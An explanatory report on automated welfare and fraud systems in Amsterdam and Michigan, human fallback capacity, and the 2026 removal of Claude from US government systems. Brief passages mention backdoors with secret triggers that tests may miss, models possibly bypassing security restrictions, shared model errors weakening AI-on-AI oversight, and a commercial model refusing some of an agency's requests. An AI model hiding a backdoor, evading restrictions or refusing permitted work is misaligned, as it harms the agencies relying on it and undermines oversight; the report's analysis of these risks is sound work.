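Amsterdam's caseworkers check every welfare application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the initial check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger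 share of the applications it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much must repay the excess.

Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal, in which the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. They therefore chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. In its simplest form,

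ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

where p is the risk score, x₁ to x₁₅ are the applicant's 15 features, b is a constant, and each f is a curve fitted in training. A caseworker can see how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

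The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. These covered only people already selected for investigation, so the model learned little about everyone else. The city also admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city helped with this audit by running the journalists' tests on its own data.

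According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision. Staff also received training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

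In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
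| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, but by every other measure the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. Both can be true because the share of applicants with nothing to investigate differed between the groups, at about 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the others (the third row divided by the fourth). With that gap, an imperfect model cannot treat the groups equally on every measure, and Lighthouse Reports notes that narrowing one difference will widen another. The gap may partly reflect how officials had treated the two groups.

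The city chose to equalise the third measure, so that needless investigations would fall equally on each group. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Amsterdam had also run the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

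To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data are investigation-worthy, counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50. The remaining 60 Western applicants are then weighted at 0.83 and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants at 1.25, which also brings those totals to about 50. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an applicant is investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to use features correlated with nationality.

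In tests, this correction removed most of the difference by nationality, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, grew wider. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still unfair to migrant women.

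### What the live pilot found

The city then used Smart Check to score nearly 1,600 live applications, from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model led to more investigations rather than fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the bias in the first test.

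The extra flags probably arose because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, which made the scores too high. If the rate fell from 50% to 7% and nothing else changed, the odds correction described for sepsis would turn a score of 0.56 into a real risk of about 9%. This estimate is rough because the 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share that contained errors. Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the problem easy to fix by raising the threshold.

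The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance is one possible explanation that deserves more attention. If the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 22% difference would mean that 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. Without any bias, a split at least that uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. With three times as many flags, the split would be 132 to 108, and chance would still produce one at least that uneven about one time in seven. The pilot was probably large enough to show that Smart Check flagged too many people, but too small to establish which group it treated unfairly.

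It is also unclear whether the model and caseworkers were compared on the same applications. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which ruled out a side-by-side comparison. Both could be partly right if officers checked the applications the model flagged but nobody screened all the applications independently. In that case, the city was comparing the pilot with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applicants.

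### Why the city stopped

The city had decided beforehand to judge Smart Check on whether it was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers. Smart Check failed on both counts. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable given the numbers. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify.

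Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had objected much earlier. It persuaded the city to drop age and other features, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants.

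Stopping Smart Check was easy because the caseworkers were still there and had done the job a few months before. But they were an imperfect fallback because the city's own test had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". A promised report on human bias has been postponed several times. In December 2023 the council asked the City of Amsterdam to act if an inquiry found racism in the department that handles benefits.

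Amsterdam's public register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

### Automatic accusations in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted its software, MiDAS, to decide as many steps of a claim as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. When an employer's wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the claimant, who had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, but it classified claimants who missed the deadline as having deceived the agency on purpose. It did the same to claimants who gave certain multiple-choice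 answers, even if they stated that they had not meant to give false information.

MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment and a penalty of two to four times the amount to be repaid. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, the state could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not seen the questionnaire. The court noted that she had been deleting the agency's emails, as many people might once they no longer need benefits.

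After the agency had turned off the automatic findings, it went back over every fraud case from the period in which the claimant had not appealed. The results appear in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
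| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These reversals total about 44,000, or 70% of 62,784 cases. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and refers to an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than these rates suggest, and its main error was to treat a mistake or an unanswered letter as fraud.

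The investigators did better than the computer alone, though they may have had different kinds of cases. Their error rate was still very high for a human check, perhaps partly because staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software. A person who applies the same faulty rule is not an independent safeguard. This was a common-cause failure, in which the software and the staff shared a faulty instruction.

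A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. The agency did not follow this advice. Review would have helped, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer, so agreeing would have been easier, especially with many cases to clear. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, though that hesitation might have been claimants' best protection.

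### Appeals as an alarm

MiDAS ran for about 22 months before the agency deactivated its automatic fraud findings. This does not seem to have been difficult. Trained staff took over the decisions and began contacting claimants and employers when they needed more information. Managers had lacked a reason to look for problems, and the fraud programme would have appeared to be working very well to anyone watching the agency's income. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

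Appeals gave a better signal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so a high reversal rate does not prove that most findings are wrong. The agency can still use it as a warning by comparing it with the usual rate. Across all kinds of cases, Michigan's judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. At that rate, the chance that 18 or more of 20 appeals would succeed is below 1 in 100,000. Twenty decided appeals would therefore have been enough to justify stopping the system and investigating, though judges need time to decide them.

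Few people appealed, however. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline because the agency made errors in notifying them. The agency also did not tell people in its notices that they could appeal late for a good reason. An agency that relies on complaints to find errors therefore has to check that its letters arrive. MiDAS counted silence as evidence of guilt, much as Cloudflare's old proxy gave every visitor the score of a bot when the real score was missing. It could have treated silence as missing information instead, by stopping whenever a letter came back undelivered or a questionnaire went unanswered.

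Amsterdam did not have to wait for appeals to find errors, because officers were already checking each flag. The pilot was also small, with 1,600 applicants. Even if Smart Check had wrongly flagged all of them, that would have been less than a twentieth of the number of false findings in Michigan, and each person would have faced an investigation instead of a bill.

### How long redress took

By December 2016 Michigan had repaid $5.4 million. In early 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, agreeing to suspend collection of the automated debts and review the findings. It completed its own review in August 2017, nearly four years after MiDAS started, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

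Some claimants received nothing from a second federal case. The courts refused to let its plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2023, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors, and Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Refunds also could not fully repair the damage, since some people had already gone through bankruptcy.

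The state kept MiDAS for its other work. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency later awarded a $78 million contract to replace it.

### Whether people can take over

Both governments ended up with human decision-makers, and plans for public services often assume that this is possible. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why it may not be. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts they could not automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

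Bainbridge argued that people are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. They cannot stay attentive for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Their skills fade without practice, and the rare cases the machine cannot handle tend to be unusually hard. A more reliable machine makes this worse because its operators get less practice, so they may need more training than the operators of a less reliable one. She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not.

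Like those first operators, Amsterdam's caseworkers already knew how to do the work without the system. If Smart Check had run for ten years, many of the people taking over from it would never have screened an application alone.

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

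The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as an early signal because the study was a simple before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or season may have contributed to the decline. According to The Hospitalist, the decline was larger at centres with higher starting rates. This could mean good doctors lose more, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away, and measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose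 from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was taken away, but the before and after rates were about the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

The two results are more compatible than they look. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the one in Poland.

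The Polish design is closer to what a public service would face when a model fails without warning, because the people who take over have been relying on it until that day. If their loss of skill is temporary, they will perform worst in the first days of the outage. Neither study provides much evidence about caseworkers, who read documents at their own pace instead of watching a moving image. A welfare office could test for the effect by having some staff work without the model for a week and comparing their decisions with those made before it was introduced.

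### How many people a switch-off needs

Skilled staff are no use as a fallback if there are too few of them. The number needed is

staff = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per person per day

The table applies this to three situations. The six hours (360 minutes) of casework per person per day and the minutes per case are assumptions. Amsterdam's daily figure comes from 1,600 applications in about three months, and Michigan's from the 40,195 cases decided by computer alone. The third row is the benefits office described at the beginning, where a model processes 10,000 forms a day.

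| Work to take over | Cases per day | Minutes per case | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening in Amsterdam | 25 | 30 | 2 |
| Fraud decisions in Michigan | 87 | 60 | 15 |
| All forms in the benefits office | 10,000 | 6 | 167 |

Amsterdam could go back to manual screening without much strain. In Michigan, about 30 people could have reviewed every finding that the computer made alone, even at two hours per case. Fifteen reviewers at $100,000 each per year would have cost the state about $2.8 million over the 22 months, compared with the $20.8 million it later refunded.

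The benefits office could not do the same. Its 10 caseworkers spend 6 minutes on each form and can handle at most 600 a day. If the model is off for one day, 9,400 forms are left over. The model normally passes on 500 forms a day, so once it is running again, the caseworkers can handle only 100 extra a day and need 94 working days to clear the backlog. Keeping 167 trained people in reserve would not solve the problem either, since sharing the 500 daily forms among them would give each person only three to practise on.

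Michigan had a backlog of this kind during the pandemic. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not made payments related to nearly 80% of them, according to an audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Manual review protects people from false accusations, but they may go without money while they wait for it. An office with far more cases than reviewers needs a simpler fallback for most cases, such as paying last month's amount and correcting it later.

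### Government without reviewers

In a speech on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said it was untenable to keep a person involved in AI tasks because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping people involved.

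Rojas was speaking about IT, not decisions on benefits. His conditions were that an AI agent have minimal privileges and that the agency first analyse its networks, isolate the sensitive parts and keep monitoring both the networks and the tools. These are sensible precautions against an agent that an attacker has taken over, but they would not have stopped MiDAS, which stayed within its permissions and did what its owners had configured it to do.

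A plan cannot work if it depends on reviewers the agency no longer employs. But an agency with few reviewers can still choose where to use them, except where the law requires a person. It could let software approve claims and have people review accusations of fraud, which are fewer and do more harm when they are wrong. Michigan has since moved in this direction with a law that forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer.

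An agency could also have people decide a small random sample of all cases without seeing the model's answer. The benefits office would need about two caseworkers to handle 100 forms a day this way. They would stay in practice, and their decisions would give the office a permanent comparison group that includes cases the model had not flagged. If the model began to misread 10% of forms, the sample would contain about ten wrong answers on the first day, so the office would not have to wait a month for complaints to reveal the problem.

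## The removal of Claude from US government systems in 2026

A public body can also lose a model that is working properly. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, removed the language model Claude from its systems after a dispute with Claude's developer, Anthropic, over how the military could use it. In June, after the government imposed export controls on two newer models, Anthropic switched them off for all its customers. Both events tested how well an organisation copes when somebody takes a component away for reasons other than a breakdown or an attack.

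### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives a detailed history of the dispute. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

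In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include one. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

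Hegseth argued that no supplier should have "veto power" over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, added that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a conflict. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

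On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth also announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal finding of a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, on 5 March according to the district court or 6 March according to the appeals court.

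### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled on the older law, which covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The company had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the formal finding, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

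On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2 to 1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. The case concerned a 2018 law on the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but the majority did not think it had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which Katsas notes that the company had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused the clause.

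Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive acts because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage". That reading would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a security threat.

The two outcomes are legally compatible. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and Lin had never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. It cannot enforce the wider boycott, and civilian agencies can buy Claude. The courts disagree about the facts, however. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism and that nothing justified skipping a hearing. The appeals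 court found that the government acted because Anthropic refused the clause, and that it could hold a hearing afterwards because it needed to act quickly.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

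### Days for civilian agencies, seven months for the Pentagon

Many civilian agencies acted within hours of the president's order. The General Services Administration, which offers other agencies a choice of AI models, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March, three days after the order, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency needs a list of its dependencies before it loses a model, because otherwise it cannot know which work will stop.

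Government lawyers later described these steps as "choosing amongst optional AI models". If the models were optional, little depended on Claude. Lin's account of the agencies' actions mentions no interruption to a public service, but her case was about Anthropic's rights, so this is weak evidence that none occurred.

Her temporary order of 26 March suspended the ban after four weeks, and some agencies kept buying Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July, and that the Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants" the model. In early September the commerce secretary said that the government and Anthropic were "in tune together", and Michael replied a day later that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

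Much more depended on Claude at the Pentagon. It was built into Maven, a data platform run by the contractor Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, adds that Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped identify possible targets. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them would be painful.

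The replacement took longer than planned. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to finish moving the classified work by October. About 90% had moved by then, according to 吳. On 5 October the BBC reported that officials had confirmed the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several of the BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran.

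According to both the statement and the sources, use had ended by 5 October, but on the sources' account the Pentagon missed its own 180-day deadline, which fell around 1 September. If the last use was on about 5 October, the removal took roughly 214 days from the order, 34 days over the limit. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report, gives the delay as about two months, which is too long given a target of the end of August.

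The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements. It could do so throughout the dispute because a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Anthropic told the appeals court that it was contradictory to call Claude a risk while requiring its supply for six more months. The arrangement does conflict with Michael's original warning that Anthropic could disable the model during an operation. It fits better with the government's later argument in court, which concerned only what Anthropic might put into future versions.

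The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, even under favourable conditions. It chose the date, the old model kept working, several rivals wanted the business, and the supplier had offered to help. An agency whose supplier closed without warning would have to do the same work without a running model.

What the Pentagon lost is harder to establish because the work is classified. Analysts cited by 吳 thought the military could lose experience and flexibility by removing a mature tool and starting again. Only the Pentagon could measure whether the new models miss more in a satellite image than Claude did, and only if it tested both on the same images before removing Claude.

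Contractors also had to make changes. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told Lin that the government's actions had thrown workflows "into disarray" and that members had to redesign products they sold to the government. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained in April that the label bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Yet after the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products completely. A company that serves both the Pentagon and a civilian agency may find it simpler to use one model for both, so the civilian agency could lose Claude even though no law required it.

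### The export-control order of June

The June suspension gave customers far less time to prepare. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can receive, but Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too. The government said it was concerned that the models might bypass their security restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The two sides agreed on safeguards, and the government lifted the controls a few weeks later.

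Any public body that used either model through Anthropic would have lost it for those weeks. The best-documented loss is at the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts communications. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, connects that loss with the supply chain dispute, so it is not clear evidence of the export order's effects.

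Anthropic disabled only its two top models, so customers could presumably return to older versions of Claude. The value of that fallback depends on how quickly they could switch. If a suspension lasts three weeks (504 hours) and the older model does the work at 80% of the usual quality, an office that switches immediately loses 0.2 × 504, or about 101 service-hours. An office that first needs five days to adapt and test its prompts loses 120 service-hours in those days and another 77 afterwards, for a total of 197, nearly twice as much.

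The June case also shows that one government decision can remove a model from every agency at once. If the government restricted models by their abilities instead of by company, an agency with contracts with three suppliers could lose the best model from each on the same day.

### What makes a model hard to replace

An organisation that has used a language model for a year has adapted much of its work to that model, even though language models look interchangeable because they all accept ordinary text.

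Staff in the benefits office might have spent months wording a prompt so that the model reports a missing income figure as missing instead of guessing. Another model may respond differently to the same prompt. The office's tests may also be tuned to the old model, because staff wrote them to catch its mistakes.

Two models with similar accuracy scores can make different errors. Suppose the old model and its replacement each misread 5% of the 10,000 daily forms, and 200 of the 500 errors are the same. The replacement then makes 300 errors a day on forms the old model read correctly. Caseworkers who have learned to look for the old mistakes may miss the new ones. A small test would also not reliably detect a real decline in accuracy, because on 500 forms chance alone can move a 95% score by about 2 percentage points in either direction.

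Government buyers also need suppliers with security approval. Anthropic's clearance for secret work took 18 months of vetting. At that pace, a supplier that started the process on the day of the ban would have finished in late August 2027. The Pentagon could move faster because other large suppliers were already available. Even after a company is approved, cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before it goes into use.

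An agency cannot replace a model alone when a contractor has built it into a larger product. The Pentagon's analysts, for example, used Maven, and Palantir had connected Claude to Maven's data and screens. Such an agency depends on the contractor's engineers and timetable, and may not know which of its other products contain the same model. For this reason, the Pentagon's removal order had to cover its contractors' current and future contracts.

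### New versions, quiet changes and retirements

Moving to a new version from the same supplier can cause many of the same problems. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It trains a new model, which replaces the old one completely. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The version for national security customers had fewer restrictions. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to resolve the problem. An agency that had tested one version would have learned little about which requests the other would refuse.

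The appeals court's argument depends on this feature of the technology. Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but it would train the next version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin answered the same concern by pointing to the Pentagon's tests of each new model, which the government had not shown to be inadequate. Such tests would probably detect a new model's refusals of military requests, but they are much less likely to detect a backdoor with a secret trigger.

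Every closed model carries this risk, whoever supplies it. At the May hearing, described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Both descriptions also fit the models that replaced it. The government argued that Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted the company. Changing supplier may restore that trust, but the Pentagon will still depend just as much on testing the next version.

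Hosted models can also change without the customer doing anything. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same prompts asking whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, partly because the June version was less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step.

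Customers can often avoid such surprises by requesting a dated version instead of the newest one, a practice called pinning. This works only until the supplier retires that version. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after complaints. Software developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept it throughout, so whether users lost the model depended on how they accessed it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That is enough for an office that only needs to rerun its tests, but much less than the seven months the Pentagon needed.

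An office can detect an unannounced change to a model by giving it the same 200 old forms every night and counting how many answers differ from the night before. Suppose about 2 answers (1%) differ on a normal night, and a new version changes about 10 (5%). Normal variation would produce that many less than once in 10,000 nights. The check doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers, so it can detect the change on the first night, but someone still has to find out whether the new answers are better or worse.

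### Why several suppliers may make the same mistakes

Having a second supplier protects an agency well against losing a model, because a ban on Anthropic does not switch off Google's model. It is less dependable protection against wrong answers, since both models may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors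 even when their developers and architectures differed. An agency that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independence than one that pairs a strong model with a weaker one.

The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for some tasks. People who write multiple-choice questions include wrong options that look right, and two models would tend to pick such an option even if they had nothing else in common. A benefits form has no such options. But other studies from 2025 point in the same direction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, found that different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, which have no answer options. The models in these studies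 are now more than a year old. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but that does not show whether the remaining mistakes are more independent.

Shared errors matter most when an office uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each misread 500 of 10,000 forms, and caseworkers look only at the forms on which the models disagree. The table compares independent errors with an invented case in which half of each model's errors fall on the same forms and the wrong figures match on 60% of those forms.

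| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forms both models misread | 25 | 250 |
| Of these, forms with the same wrong figure | 8 | 150 |
| Disagreements sent to caseworkers | 967 | 600 |

When the models share errors, about 18 times as many wrong figures pass unnoticed. Caseworkers also get fewer disagreements to review, so a manager who watched only their queue would think the models had improved. As with paired weather models, the benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap, so the agency has to measure the overlap on its own forms, using answers that people have checked.

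### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy protects against some of these problems and leaves others untouched:

| Remedy | If the supplier withdraws the model | If the government bans the supplier | If a version changes | If models share an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Helps once its model is approved and tested | Helps | Helps during the repair | Helps only partly |
| A locally held open-weight model | Helps | No help if the ban covers that model | Helps, as the copy stays the same | No help if it shares the error |
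| Contract terms | Notice gives time to prepare | Little help | Helps through notice and pinning | No help |
| Practised switching | Shortens the interruption | Shortens it | Reveals differences early | Reveals some of them |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The supplier cannot withdraw or alter that copy, but the agency has to provide the hardware and engineers, and replace the model before it becomes outdated. A local copy also does not protect against a political decision. The Pentagon removed the Claude models from its systems even though Anthropic could not access them there. For the benefits office, an open-weight model that can only extract figures from forms may be a better backup than a second general assistant, because the office can test it thoroughly on that one task.

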